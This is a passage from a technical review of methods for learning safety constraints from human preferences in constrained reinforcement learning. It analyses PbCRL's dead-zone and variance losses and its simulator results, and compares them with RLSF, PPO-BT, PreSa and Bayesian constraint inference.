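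Measurements from the same family of simulated tasks partly support the argument. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained policies with five standard algorithms, then ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the worst ten. In one navigation task with a cost threshold of 25, policies trained with constrained policy optimisation had an average cost of 19, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139 and accounted for almost three-quarters of the total cost. For the three algorithms with the highest returns on that task, the worst tenth accounted for only about a quarter. Compressing the tail therefore distorts the average more for some policies than for others.

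Li and colleagues attribute the underestimated averages to the Bradley-Terry model, which they say tends to produce a symmetric distribution of costs. They did see a fairly symmetric distribution in a navigation task, but the model doesn't imply one. It describes how often people make mistakes, not how costs vary across runs, and it could recover a long tail from enough answers that follow its formula. The underestimates more likely come from answers that contain no mistakes and a loss that hardly changes once the model is nearly certain of an answer.

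Recovering the tail would only correct the average. Even with a perfect cost function, PbCRL would accept the policy with an average of 19.

### The dead zone

PbCRL trains a neural network that gives each state and action a cost $\hat c(s,a)$, and adds up the discounted costs to get $\hat C(\tau)$. Its loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pair}} + \mathcal L_{\text{safe}} + \mathcal L_{\text{var}}.$$

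The first is the usual loss for comparisons. For each pair, let $\mu_1=1$ and $\mu_2=0$ if the evaluator judges $\tau_1$ safer, and the reverse if she judges $\tau_2$ safer. Then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pair}} = -\,\mathbb E\Big[\mu_1\log\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1)\big)+\mu_2\log\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_1)-\hat C(\tau_2)\big)\Big].$$

The second uses the safety labels, with $\epsilon=1$ for safe and $\epsilon=0$ for unsafe:

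$$\mathcal L_{\text{safe}} = -\,\mathbb E\Big[\epsilon\log\sigma\big(-\hat C(\tau)\big)+(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau)-\delta\big)\Big].$$

Without $\delta$, this would be the loss for a comparison with the imagined trajectory. $\delta$ is a positive number, the upper edge of what Li and colleagues call the dead zone. Including it pushes the learned costs of unsafe trajectories above $\delta$ rather than just above zero. For example, if $\delta=1$ and an unsafe trajectory has a learned cost of 0.5, the ordinary loss pushes that cost up with strength $1-\sigma(0.5)=0.38$, while the loss with the dead zone pushes it up with strength $1-\sigma(-0.5)=0.62$.

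The dead zone also moves the boundary when evaluators disagree. Under the safety loss alone, a trajectory that half of them call safe would have a cost of zero without the dead zone, but with $\delta=1$ its cost is 0.5, which is on the unsafe side. About 59% of them have to call it safe for its cost to be zero or less. This makes the constraint more cautious about borderline cases, whatever the shape of the tail.

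### What the theorem proves

Li and colleagues prove that, after the same number of training steps, the dead zone gives every unsafe trajectory a higher learned cost than the ordinary safety loss would. They conclude that the distribution of learned costs has a heavier right tail. But higher costs don't guarantee a heavier tail, since adding 1 to the cost of every unsafe trajectory would raise them all without making the tail heavier. The theorem also doesn't show that the learned distribution approaches the true one, and a large enough $\delta$ can make the learned distribution overshoot the true one.

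The equations in the proof also limit how much the dead zone can achieve. With step size $\eta$, each training step changes an unsafe trajectory's cost as follows:

$$\text{ordinary loss: } \hat C \leftarrow \hat C+\eta\big(1-\sigma(\hat C)\big), \qquad \text{dead zone: } \hat C \leftarrow \hat C+\eta\big(1-\sigma(\hat C-\delta)\big).$$

Subtracting $\delta$ from the cost in the second rule gives the first rule with a starting point $\delta$ lower. Under the first rule, for any normal step size, a cost that starts below another stays below it. So the dead zone raises the cost of an unsafe trajectory by less than $\delta$.

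The increase also approaches $\delta$ as training continues. If $\delta=1$ and the cost starts at zero, training with small steps until the number of steps times the step size reaches 100 gives a cost of about 4.57 under the ordinary loss and 5.55 with the dead zone. A trajectory just over the threshold gets the same increase as a disastrous one, because both have the same label. In the example with ten runs, the disastrous run's cost would rise from 5 to less than 6, so the average would stay below −0.3 and the policy would still pass.

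Like the proof, this calculation considers only the safety loss and treats each trajectory's cost as a number that training can change freely. But in PbCRL, one network scores all the steps. If a safe and an unsafe trajectory share most of their steps, raising the cost of the unsafe one will also raise the cost of the safe one. Training on the safe trajectory's label then lowers both costs, and the theorem doesn't establish where they end up.

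The shared network could also produce the long tail that the theorem does not establish. Suppose it learns a cost $u$ for each collision step and $v$ for each remaining step. Raising $u$ by 0.1 adds 2.1 to the cost of a run with 21 collision steps and 20 to that of a run with 200. If the training data also includes labelled runs just above and just below the threshold of 20, $u$ and $v$ must give a run with 20 collision steps a total cost of about zero. For runs of 1,000 steps, ignoring discounting, this means $v=-u/49$. The policy in the example would then have an average learned cost of about $4.6u$, which is positive, so it would correctly fail.

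However, the network may not assign the same cost to every collision step. It could assign a high cost to hitting an obstacle at speed and almost none to staying stuck against it for another 200 steps. Those costs may be enough to rank and classify the training runs, but they would again fail to show how costly the worst runs are.

### Rewarding spread

The third term rewards the network for giving different trajectories different costs:

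$$\mathcal L_{\text{var}} = -\,\zeta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat C(\tau)\big)}{H(p(\mu))}, \qquad H(p(\mu))=-\sum p(\mu)\ln p(\mu).$$

The variance is over a batch of trajectories, $H$ is the entropy of the preference answers and $\zeta$ is a small weight. Li and colleagues call this a signal-to-noise ratio, with the variance as the signal and the entropy as the noise.

The entropy $H$ is a poor measure of noise, though, because it depends on how often the answer is "the first one" or "the second one". If the safer run comes first in half the pairs, $H$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, whether the answers are perfect or random. $H$ also doesn't depend on the cost network, so during training it only rescales $\zeta$, and the term in effect rewards spread.

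*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to everything a language model is likely to produce, even if it ranks every answer correctly. The lower bound on training time is proportional to the variance of these scores to the power of $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the bound ten times as large.

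Razin and colleagues calculate the variance over outputs of the current policy, whereas PbCRL calculates it over a batch of stored trajectories, many of which may come from older policies. Razin and colleagues also normalise the scores in their experiments, because multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$ without separating good outputs from bad ones any more clearly. PbCRL's formula does not include this normalisation.

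Li and colleagues also show that the variance of the learned cost appears in an upper bound on the policy gradient, which training uses to update the policy. But raising the upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the gradient. If the cost varies only because other drivers behave unpredictably, and nothing the car does affects it, the gradient is zero however large the variance.

The term also doesn't correct a wrong average, because it pushes each cost away from the batch average in proportion to its distance from that average. In the ten-run example, the disastrous run's cost is 5.4 above the average and the other nine are each 0.6 below. The upward push on the disastrous run equals the combined downward push on the other nine, so the average stays at −0.4 if the costs can change freely.

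Spread may still be useful during training. PbCRL multiplies the learned cost by a penalty coefficient that changes in proportion to the average learned cost. If every cost doubles, the coefficient changes twice as fast and multiplies costs that are twice as large, so the penalty adapts four times as fast. This could partly explain why a small $\zeta$ sped up learning in the experiments, while a larger one made it unstable.

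### Labelling before and during policy training

PbCRL collects most of its feedback before policy training begins. In the robot and driving experiments, 18,000 of the 20,000 queries belonged to this offline stage, with $\delta$ fixed, for example at 1. This saves people from answering questions throughout training, but it requires suitable trajectories in advance. Li and colleagues took theirs from an agent trained with PPO-Lagrangian, which uses the true cost. The network therefore learned from the behaviour of an agent trained with access to the limit, and nobody would have such an agent in a real application.

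The remaining queries come during policy training. At regular intervals, the evaluator labels a small batch of new trajectories, and PbCRL compares two rates. One is the share of trajectories with a learned cost above zero, $\hat P_{\text{vio}}$, and the other is the share that the evaluator called unsafe, $P_{\text{vio}}$. It then adjusts the dead zone by gradient descent on the squared difference:

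$$\mathcal L_\delta=\big(\hat P_{\text{vio}}-P_{\text{vio}}\big)^2, \qquad \delta\leftarrow\delta-\eta_\delta\,\nabla_\delta\mathcal L_\delta.$$

The formula is meant to raise $\delta$ when the network finds fewer violations than the evaluator and lower it when the network finds more. That is reasonable, but as written the formula never changes $\delta$. For a given network, both rates are counts that don't depend on $\delta$, so the gradient is zero. The dead zone affects the first rate only later, through further training of the network. A working program needs to approximate this delayed effect, and the paper doesn't specify how.

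Even a perfect adjustment would match only the number of violations, not their severity. In the example with ten runs, the evaluator calls one run unsafe and the network gives one run a cost above zero. Both rates are 10%, so $\delta$ stays the same, although the true average cost is over the threshold and the learned average is under it. The share of unsafe runs can also make an acceptable policy look unsafe. If half of a policy's runs have a cost of 25 and the rest have a cost of zero, half the runs exceed a threshold of 20, but the average cost is only 12.5.

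TraCeS avoids this mismatch by limiting the share of unacceptable runs, which the labels measure directly. PbCRL could do the same, but it would then enforce a different constraint from the one it was designed to learn.

### From the learned cost to a policy

PbCRL trains the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, using the learned cost in place of the true one. One network predicts future reward and another predicts future learned cost. From these predictions, the program estimates how much more reward and how much more cost an action leads to than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Calling these differences $A^R$ and $A^C$, it favours actions with a high value of

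$$A^R-\lambda A^C.$$

The usual PPO-Lagrangian rule updates the multiplier $\lambda$ using the average learned cost and a threshold of zero. For the policy with nine fairly safe runs and one disaster, the average learned cost is −0.4, so with a step size of 0.01 the multiplier falls by 0.004, which weakens the penalty for danger. Under the true costs and the threshold of 20, the multiplier should instead rise by 0.045.

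Li and colleagues also prove that the whole procedure converges to a locally optimal policy. The proof assumes that the cost network learns much faster than the policy, and the policy much faster than $\lambda$, so it can treat the slower quantities as fixed while the faster ones converge. The proof does not cover the changing dead zone.

The proof also assumes that training the cost network converges, which the variance term makes doubtful. As the network scales up all its costs, the variance grows with the square of the scale, while the other two losses grow at most linearly, so the total loss falls without limit. If the network doesn't fit every answer, training can still settle in a local minimum when $\zeta$ is small. If it fits them all, larger costs reduce all three terms, and only stopping early or limiting the network's output will keep the costs from growing.

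Even if all the assumptions hold, the policy is optimal only for the constraint the network has learned. A policy with a true average of 24.5 could satisfy the theorem, as long as its learned average is at most zero.

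## What the comparison experiments found in robot and driving simulators

A policy can stay within a learned limit and still break the true one. Li and colleagues tested how often this happens in simulators, where they could grade each policy with the true cost. They ran PbCRL on six robot tasks and two highway tasks, using five random seeds, and compared it with RLSF, PPO-BT, and PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. PPO-BT is an adaptation of Safe RLHF that learns a cost function from comparisons and safety labels with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. It lacks PbCRL's dead zone, which pushes up the learned cost of unsafe runs, and PbCRL's term that rewards spread. Each method that had to learn the cost was allowed 20,000 queries.

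### Six robot tasks

The robot tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments. Three of them reward a robot for running forward but limit its speed, with a threshold of 5 steps over the speed limit per episode. The other three are harder and involve steering a small robot among obstacles. In Goal, the robot must reach a series of targets without entering hazard zones or hitting vases. In Push, it must move a box to a target past hazards and pillars. In Button, it must press the right button while avoiding hazards, moving obstacles and the wrong buttons. Each collision adds 1 to the cost, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

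The table gives the average return and, after the slash, the average true cost.

| Task (threshold) | PPO-Lagrangian, true cost | PbCRL | RLSF | PPO-BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.50 / 20.70 | 23.41 / 18.50 | 5.78 / 8.20 | 24.26 / 26.97 |
| Push (35) | 4.77 / 36.17 | 3.20 / 34.86 | 1.07 / 20.05 | 4.09 / 41.85 |
| Button (40) | 8.96 / 38.25 | 8.73 / 37.51 | −2.01 / 4.26 | 9.01 / 50.78 |

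PPO-BT exceeded the threshold by 20% to 35% on these tasks, while PbCRL stayed just under it. RLSF was very safe but achieved little. On Goal and Button, PbCRL earned almost as much reward as the method that was given the true cost.

The results on the three running tasks are less clear. PPO-BT averaged 5.58 on HalfCheetah and 5.89 on Humanoid, slightly over the limit of 5, but its results varied by about 2 between seeds, so five seeds are too few to show that it would usually exceed the limit. On Walker2d, PPO-BT, which uses the standard Bradley-Terry model, did better than PbCRL by the paper's own criteria, because it stayed under the limit at 4.91 and had a higher return (2,807 against 2,659).

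PbCRL also had lower returns than PPO-Lagrangian, by 10% to 13% on the running tasks and 33% on Push. On Push, the two policies had almost the same true cost, so PbCRL should have been able to get about the same return if it had learned the true constraint. Its learned cost may penalise some harmless behaviour that the task needs while failing to penalise some collisions, although unstable training could also have reduced the return.

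The results support a weaker claim than the one in Li and colleagues' summary for general readers, which describes the trained systems as "strictly respecting safety boundaries". A policy that meets the limit on Goal still has about 18 collisions in an average episode. On Button, PbCRL averaged 37.51 with a spread of 5.65. If that spread is the standard deviation between seeds, one or two of the five policies probably finished above 40.

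### Two highway tasks

For driving, Li and colleagues used Driver, the simulator from the RLSF experiments, with its blocked-road and lane-change scenarios. The threshold was 0.1.

| Scenario | PPO-Lagrangian, true cost | PbCRL | RLSF | PPO-BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked road | 39.1 / 0.05 | 36.4 / 0.07 | 31.8 / 0.05 | 38.5 / 0.12 |
| Lane change | 51.6 / 0.01 | 51.4 / 0.08 | 44.9 / 0.06 | 51.5 / 0.14 |

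The results are similar to those in the navigation tasks. PPO-BT exceeded the limit in both scenarios, while PbCRL and RLSF stayed within it. RLSF's returns were only 13% to 19% below those of PPO-Lagrangian, so it did much better here than on Goal or Button.

The paper describes PbCRL as mirroring the performance of PPO-Lagrangian, but only their returns are similar. In the lane change, PPO-Lagrangian had a slightly higher return than PbCRL and an eighth of the cost. Safe driving evidently reduced the return very little in that scenario, so PbCRL gained nothing from its extra violations. They were within the limit, but a cost function that correctly identified the dangerous moments would have given the policy a reason to avoid at least some of them during training.

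### Accuracy is a poor guide

On Button, the cost function that classified runs as safe or unsafe more accurately did not produce the safer policy. PPO-BT's cost function correctly classified about 82% of runs, and PbCRL's about 80%. But the policy trained with PPO-BT had a true cost of 50.78, above the limit of 40, while the policy trained with PbCRL stayed under the limit.

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, although calling a run with 200 collisions safe distorts the average cost far more than calling one with 21 collisions safe. Accuracy also depends on which runs are in the test. Policy training shifts the robot towards behaviour that earns a high return at a low learned cost, so it can produce the runs whose cost the learned function underestimates.

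At the end of training on Button, PPO-BT's policy had an average learned cost of −0.51, which is within the learned limit of zero. It still broke the true limit because the learned constraint was too loose. The cause is less clear on Push, where the policy's average learned cost was 1.62. That policy broke both the learned and true limits, and incomplete policy training may account for part of its excess cost.

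RLSF's accuracy is even less informative. It classified 83% of runs correctly on Goal, but its average learned cost was 89.5 when the true cost was 8.2. This is possible because Li and colleagues calculated accuracy and cost differently. For accuracy, they summed each state's estimated log-odds of being safe, but for policy training, they used a cost of 1 for every state whose estimated probability of being safe was below one half. Suppose 900 states in a run have a 0.9 probability of being safe and the other 100 have a 0.4 probability. The sum of the log-odds is far above zero, so the run counts as safe, but its learned cost is 100, five times the threshold on Goal.

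### Comparing whole distributions

Li and colleagues also compared the distributions of learned and true costs using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so a smaller distance is better. If one distribution has the same shape as another but its values are all 10 units higher, the distance is 10.

| Task | PbCRL | PPO-BT | RLSF |
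|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 16.8 | 42.7 | 68.1 |
| Push | 20.3 | 36.5 | 82.4 |
| Button | 44.3 | 78.8 | 165.5 |

Within each task, the final true cost was closer to the threshold when the distance was smaller. The paper treats this as evidence that PbCRL works because it reproduces the long tail of the true costs. In a further test on Goal, the team scored 5,000 runs with each cost function. The average cost was above the threshold under the true function and PbCRL's, but below it under PPO-BT's. So PPO-BT underestimated the average cost, at least on those runs.

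This makes the distance more useful than accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the tail is what matters. The distance also grows when the average is wrong or the costs are on the wrong scale, even if the shape is right. Learned costs have their own zero point and units, so the distance depends on how the researchers convert them. Li and colleagues mention normalising the costs for their plots but don't give a formula.

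The blocked-road scenario is a counterexample to their explanation. With error-free answers, the distances were practically the same, at 5.9 for PbCRL and 6.0 for PPO-BT, but only PPO-BT broke the limit. Something other than the overall match between the distributions must have made the difference.

Neither the distance nor the total cost shows which dangers a model has learned. A cost function for Goal could penalise hazard zones too heavily and vases too lightly and still produce about the right total. The resulting policy might pass the test in rooms with few vases but fail in a room full of them. Chirra and colleagues at least transferred their learned cost to another robot, whereas Li and colleagues tested each cost function only on the task it came from.

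### What the dead zone contributes

Li and colleagues varied the dead zone's upper edge, $\delta$, during the first stage of training to see how much the dead zone matters. Each cell gives return, true cost and Wasserstein distance.

| $\delta$ | Goal (threshold 20) | Push (threshold 35) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.55 / 28.05 / 38.9 | 4.15 / 42.50 / 36.1 |
| 0.1 | 24.79 / 27.46 / 33.5 | 3.81 / 40.26 / 35.8 |
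| 1 | 23.41 / 18.50 / 16.8 | 3.20 / 34.86 / 20.3 |
| 2 | 22.51 / 16.49 / 29.1 | 2.96 / 30.91 / 23.6 |

This is the paper's best evidence that the dead zone is useful. With $\delta = 0$, PbCRL was about as unsafe as PPO-BT, so its other features weren't enough to keep it within the limit. With $\delta = 1$, the true cost on Goal fell by a third, but accuracy rose only from 84% to 87%. Accuracy on Goal peaked at 88% with $\delta = 2$, even though the distance had become much worse again.

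The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the dead zone makes the policy more cautious without recovering the tail. A larger $\delta$ always reduced the true cost and nearly always the return, as a general increase in caution would. Under the safety loss alone, the dead zone adds at most $\delta$ to the learned cost of each unsafe run. If half of a policy's runs are unsafe and $\delta = 1$, the average learned cost rises by up to 0.5, which has the same effect on the limit as keeping the ordinary loss and requiring an average of −0.5 instead of zero. Li and colleagues did not compare PbCRL with PPO-BT under a stricter learned limit, so it's hard to know whether the dead zone improves the cost function or only makes the policy more cautious.

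In a simulator, researchers can choose $\delta$ by trying several values and seeing which one brings the true cost just below the threshold. A company with a real robot can't do this because it has no true cost to check. If it chose 0.1 for a task like Goal, its robot would exceed the limit by more than a third, while a value of 2 would make the robot unnecessarily cautious.

PbCRL is supposed to correct a poor starting value of $\delta$ during policy training by adjusting it with new labels. However, starting values of 0 and 2 led to final costs of 28.05 and 16.49 on Goal. If the adjustment was active in this test, it was too weak to bring the final costs close to each other. The published formula gives a gradient of zero, which would explain this.

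### New labels during training

The second stage was still useful. When Li and colleagues skipped it and trained the policy with the first stage's cost function, the true cost was 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, both over the limit. The full method reduced these to 18.50 and 34.86, but returns also fell, from 24.79 to 23.41 on Goal and from 3.77 to 3.20 on Push.

The benefit may come from the new labels rather than from adjusting $\delta$. During training, the policy begins to behave in ways the original data did not cover, and labels on its latest runs can correct the cost function there. Testing a version that used the new labels but kept $\delta$ fixed would separate the two effects. This stage used only 2,000 of the 20,000 queries, so a small number of well-timed answers seems to have been enough to bring both policies under the limit.

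On Goal, adding the term that rewards spread at its recommended weight raised the final return from 20.7 to 23.4, and the policy reached a safe cost sooner. Halfway through training, the true cost was 18.4 with the term and 24.8 without it. By the end, the costs were nearly the same, at 18.5 with the term and 18.4 without it. With a weight ten times larger, learning became unstable and the final return was only 6.5.

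### One threshold for every task

Li and colleagues set a different threshold for each type of task, arguing that a single value would be too loose for easy tasks and too strict for hard ones. To test this, they set the threshold to 20 for every task. This was much stricter than the usual 35 for Push and 40 for Button, and even PPO-Lagrangian's return fell to 1.81 on Push and 2.62 on Button. They conclude that the methods became indistinguishable.

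That is roughly true of the returns of PbCRL and PPO-BT but not of their safety. PPO-BT's true cost was well over the new limit, at 28.21 on Push and 25.72 on Button, while PbCRL's was 20.66 and 19.10. The stricter test therefore supports the main result better than the paper suggests. PbCRL did slightly exceed the limit on Push and on HalfCheetah, where its cost was 20.25. PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded it on HalfCheetah, with a cost of 20.78, so a small excess doesn't necessarily mean the learned constraint is wrong.

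### Why RLSF did so badly

RLSF's results on the navigation tasks in the later comparison differ greatly from those in its own paper. On Goal, Chirra and colleagues originally reported a return of 24.65, more than four times the later figure. The two papers used different labels and sometimes different thresholds. The table gives RLSF's average return in each paper.

| Task | Labels in the RLSF paper | RLSF paper (threshold) | PbCRL paper (threshold) |
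|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Whole runs | 2,113 (0) | 2,084 (5) |
| Walker2d | Whole runs | 2,783 (0) | 2,415 (5) |
| Goal | Single steps | 24.65 (40) | 5.78 (20) |
| Push | Single steps | 2.68 (35) | 1.07 (35) |

The threshold can't be the main reason. It was the same for Push in both papers, and RLSF still lost more than half its return. On Goal, PPO-Lagrangian earned 23.50 with the stricter threshold, so a good policy was possible.

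The labels better explain the low returns, which Li and colleagues attribute to RLSF's tendency to overestimate costs when each label covers many steps. On HalfCheetah, where the RLSF paper had also used whole runs, the two results almost agree. The result on Goal confirms a weakness that Chirra and colleagues had already found.

This harmed the policy because RLSF compares its learned cost with the original threshold. On Goal, the policy's learned cost was 89.5 at the end of training, against a limit of 20. When the learned cost is that far above the limit, PPO-Lagrangian keeps raising the penalty, and eventually avoiding behavior wrongly marked as unsafe outweighs doing the task. On Button, the return was negative even though the true cost was only about a tenth of the limit.

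The labels may also have conflicted with RLSF's assumption that a run is safe only if every step in it is safe. The labeller in the PbCRL experiments called a run on Goal safe if its total cost was 20 or less, so if RLSF received those labels, some runs marked safe contained collisions. Even a good policy on Goal has nearly 20 collisions per run, so labelling by RLSF's rule would hardly have helped, since almost every run would have been marked unsafe.

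RLSF doesn't always fail with coarse labels. Low and colleagues also gave it labels that allowed some unsafe steps, and they describe their method, TraCeS, as competitive with it on many tasks rather than clearly better. Li and colleagues show that PbCRL makes better use of labels on whole runs in these navigation tasks, but not that it would beat RLSF if an evaluator could label single steps.

### A comparison built on the true cost

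The simulated labeller in the robot and driving tasks could tell a run with 20 collisions from one with 21. Li and colleagues used human answers only in a language-model test, and these came from an existing dataset. In that test, PbCRL did somewhat better than Safe RLHF, with harmlessness win rates of 82.1% and 76.5% respectively, as judged by another language model. However, a model trained only to be helpful also became more harmless, so helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted less than speed and safety do for a robot.

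People would struggle to provide this much feedback. If each query shows two complete 30-second runs, 20,000 queries would take about 333 hours to watch.

The true cost also influenced which runs the labeller saw, because the first stage used runs from an agent trained with it. Such an agent learns to stay near the limit, so its runs probably included many that were barely safe or barely unsafe, which are the most useful examples for finding a boundary. Recordings of careful human drivers would contain few unsafe runs, and an untrained robot would produce few safe ones.

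Using this agent's runs could also have given PbCRL an unfair advantage, since Li and colleagues describe the other methods as learning fully online, from the runs of their own policies. This probably didn't decide the comparison with PPO-BT, because PbCRL with $\delta = 0$ kept its two stages but still had a cost of 28.05 on Goal, close to PPO-BT's 26.97. The source of the data could matter more in the comparison with RLSF. Repeating the first stage with runs from an agent that had never used the true cost would test this.

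No other group appears to have replicated the PbCRL results. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) has the closest newer experiment, which includes a method based on Safe RLHF in six environments adapted from Safety Gymnasium and a similar collection. The method learns from preferences about safety alone, but it adds the learned safety score to the task reward instead of limiting the average cost, so the experiment doesn't test whether a Bradley-Terry model puts that limit in the wrong place.

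PbCRL adjusts its dead zone without a statistical guarantee. *Certified Safety Curation* addresses this weakness more directly by drawing the runs for labelling at random from a fixed dataset, which allows an exact statistical test for that dataset.

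## Separating safety from other aims in people's preferences

The simulated labeller in the PbCRL experiments judged only safety. A person who says which of two drives she prefers usually weighs safety against speed, comfort and where she wants to go. Suppose one drive takes 20 minutes, and the other takes 15 but cuts in once ahead of a lorry. If she values each minute saved at $w$ and avoiding the cut-in at $k$, she prefers the faster drive whenever $5w > k$. This may be because she is in a great hurry or because she thinks the manoeuvre is harmless, but a learner that treats her answer as a judgement about safety will classify cutting in as safe in both cases.

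Researchers have tried to isolate the safety part of people's preferences by asking about safety separately, subtracting a known task reward, and looking for what people with different goals have in common.

### Two separate questions

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, ask people which of two recorded segments does the task better, and separately whether each segment is safe. Unlike Safe RLHF and PbCRL, their method doesn't need people to judge which segment is safer. The full paper dates from December 2025, and they presented a three-page version at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents.

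Their method, PreSa, learns a policy directly, without a reward or cost function. It first imitates all the recorded segments, safe and unsafe, which gives a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It then scores each segment $\sigma$ by how much more likely the new policy $\pi$ makes the recorded actions:

$$\psi(\sigma)=\beta\sum_t \gamma^t \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

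With $y=1$ for a safe label, $y=-1$ for an unsafe one and $z$ for the average score, the probability the policy gives to the correct label is

$$p(y\mid\sigma)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y(\psi(\sigma)-z)}}.$$

A safe segment that scores 3 above the average gets a probability of 0.95, and an unsafe segment gets the same probability if it scores 3 below the average. Training maximizes the likelihood of the task preferences under a Bradley-Terry model while keeping the average of $p$ at or above $\delta$, which is 0.9 or 0.95. A multiplier like the one in PPO-Lagrangian enforces this constraint. A fast but dangerous segment can therefore be preferred in its comparison and still become less likely because of its label.

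However, this limit applies to how the policy scores recorded segments, not to how often its own behaviour is unsafe. Gong and colleagues define an acceptable policy as one that reaches $\delta$ on every segment, but training only requires the average to reach $\delta$. With $\delta=0.95$, a policy could be completely wrong about one segment in twenty and still pass. They also prove that the average on the dataset is close to the average over all segments from the same source. They conclude that a policy that passes will stay safe when deployed, but this doesn't follow, because a new policy behaves differently from the ones that produced the data.

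### Results with scripted and human answers

A script generated most of the answers. Gong and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of segments for each of 38 simulated tasks, with preferences based on the true reward and labels based on the true cost. The table shows average reward before the slash and average cost after it, with cost scaled so that the threshold is 1. The last column shows results for a policy that imitates only the runs that are safe according to the true cost.

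| Simulator (tasks) | PreSa | Safe RLHF, adapted | Imitating safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (21) | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.32 / 1.70 | 0.34 / 0.75 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 1.49 | 0.52 / 0.82 |
| MetaDrive, driving (9) | 0.32 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 1.25 | 0.18 / 0.58 |

PreSa stayed within the threshold on 31 of the 38 tasks, compared with about a dozen for the adapted version of Safe RLHF. It was clearly safer but earned less reward. The claim that PreSa outperforms methods with access to the true reward and cost holds against simple imitation in the driving simulator, but in Safety Gym, imitating safe runs earned more reward with lower cost.

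The paper's main table shows only ten of the Safety Gym tasks and gives PreSa an average cost of 0.78, but the ten costs average 0.89. Over all 21 tasks, the average is above the threshold. On two tasks that limit a running robot's speed, PreSa's costs were 4.1 and 5.9 times the threshold, even though every label was correct.

An experiment by Gong and colleagues shows why it is useful to ask about the task even when a segment is unsafe. When they removed every pair in which the preferred segment was unsafe, average reward in Bullet Safety Gym fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the lost reward, since PreSa still reached a reward of 0.42 with only 100 unfiltered pairs. Unsafe segments can evidently contain a lot of information about how to do the task.

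The designer still has to choose $\delta$. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.85 raised the average cost in Bullet Safety Gym from 0.81 to 1.68. As with PbCRL's dead zone, finding a good value requires a true cost to check against.

Gong and colleagues also collected answers from people for two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. The labellers compared segments on task performance, labelled them for safety, and gave "general preferences" that took both into account. They did these jobs in separate sessions, with the segments in a new order, to minimize the influence of one answer on the next. Human evaluators then judged the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each drive.

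PreSa's drives were safe 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a policy trained on the general preferences and 63% for the adapted Safe RLHF. The evaluators also rated PreSa highest for doing the task. These results are only weak evidence for asking about safety separately. The paper reports ten trajectories per method across three random seeds. If that means 30 drives per task, PreSa had 51 safe drives out of 60 and the general-preference policy had 46. PreSa also received two safety labels with every comparison, so it may have done better because it had more feedback rather than because the feedback was separate. The paper does not give the number of labellers or of pairs they judged.

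### Subtracting a known task

If the designer already knows how much the task is worth, an ordinary preference can be enough to separate safety from other aims. In the example of the two drives, if a minute is worth 1 point, a passenger who prefers the slower drive must think that cutting in is worse than losing 5 points.

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, use this idea to learn from ranked demonstrations. They write the reward for being in state $s$ as

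$$r_\theta(s)=\sum_j\big(w_j+c_j p_j\big)\,\phi_j(s).$$

Each feature $\phi_j$ describes the state, for example whether the robot is in a certain region, and the designer knows its task weight $w_j$. The unknowns are the penalty $p_j$ and the switch $c_j$, which is 1 if the feature is constrained and 0 if it isn't.

The program must use the penalties to explain any part of the ranking that the known reward doesn't. If the passenger disliked the faster drive because of its hard braking, and braking isn't among the features, the program will assign the penalty to the cut-in instead.

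### A margin for serious violations

Papadimitriou and Brown have a person sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, because comparing every pair would take a long time. Each demonstration in a better group then counts as preferred to each one in a worse group. Sorting 180 demonstrations into three groups of 60 takes 180 decisions and produces 10,800 comparisons.

The plain Bradley-Terry model treats all these preferences alike, although brushing a branch is much less serious than hitting a pedestrian. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore subtract a margin $m_{k\ell}$ that depends on the two groups:

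$$P(\tau_i\succ\tau_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta(\bar r_i-\bar r_j)-m_{k\ell})}}.$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the average reward per step of demonstration $\tau_i$, and $\beta$ describes how consistently the person chooses. With $\beta=1$, no margin and a difference of 2 in average reward, the predicted chance that the person prefers the better demonstration is 88%. A margin of 2 lowers this chance to 50%, and the difference must grow to 4 to restore it to 88%. The margin thus makes the program learn a larger gap between the groups. PbCRL's dead zone, by contrast, is the same for every unsafe run.

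The size of the margin comes from asking the expert an extra question about how the gaps between ratings compare. In one test, the expert is assumed to answer that the gap between bad and very bad is about four times the gap between good and bad. The program tries several sets of margins and keeps one that roughly reproduces this ratio. This supplies some of the information about severity that comparisons lack, if people can estimate such ratios.

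### A range of possible constraints

The program finds the penalties without training a policy. It starts with a random guess and repeatedly flips one switch or changes one penalty. It keeps the change if it makes the rankings more probable. Otherwise, it keeps the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. Over many steps, the guesses approximate the posterior distribution, which is the probability of each possible constraint given the rankings.

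A posterior can show what the person's answers haven't determined. If no demonstration enters a region, the rankings fit any penalty there equally well, so the range of plausible values stays wide. The drone's teachers rarely corrected it near the bottom of the gate, and a posterior could have shown that the bottom edge was still unknown.

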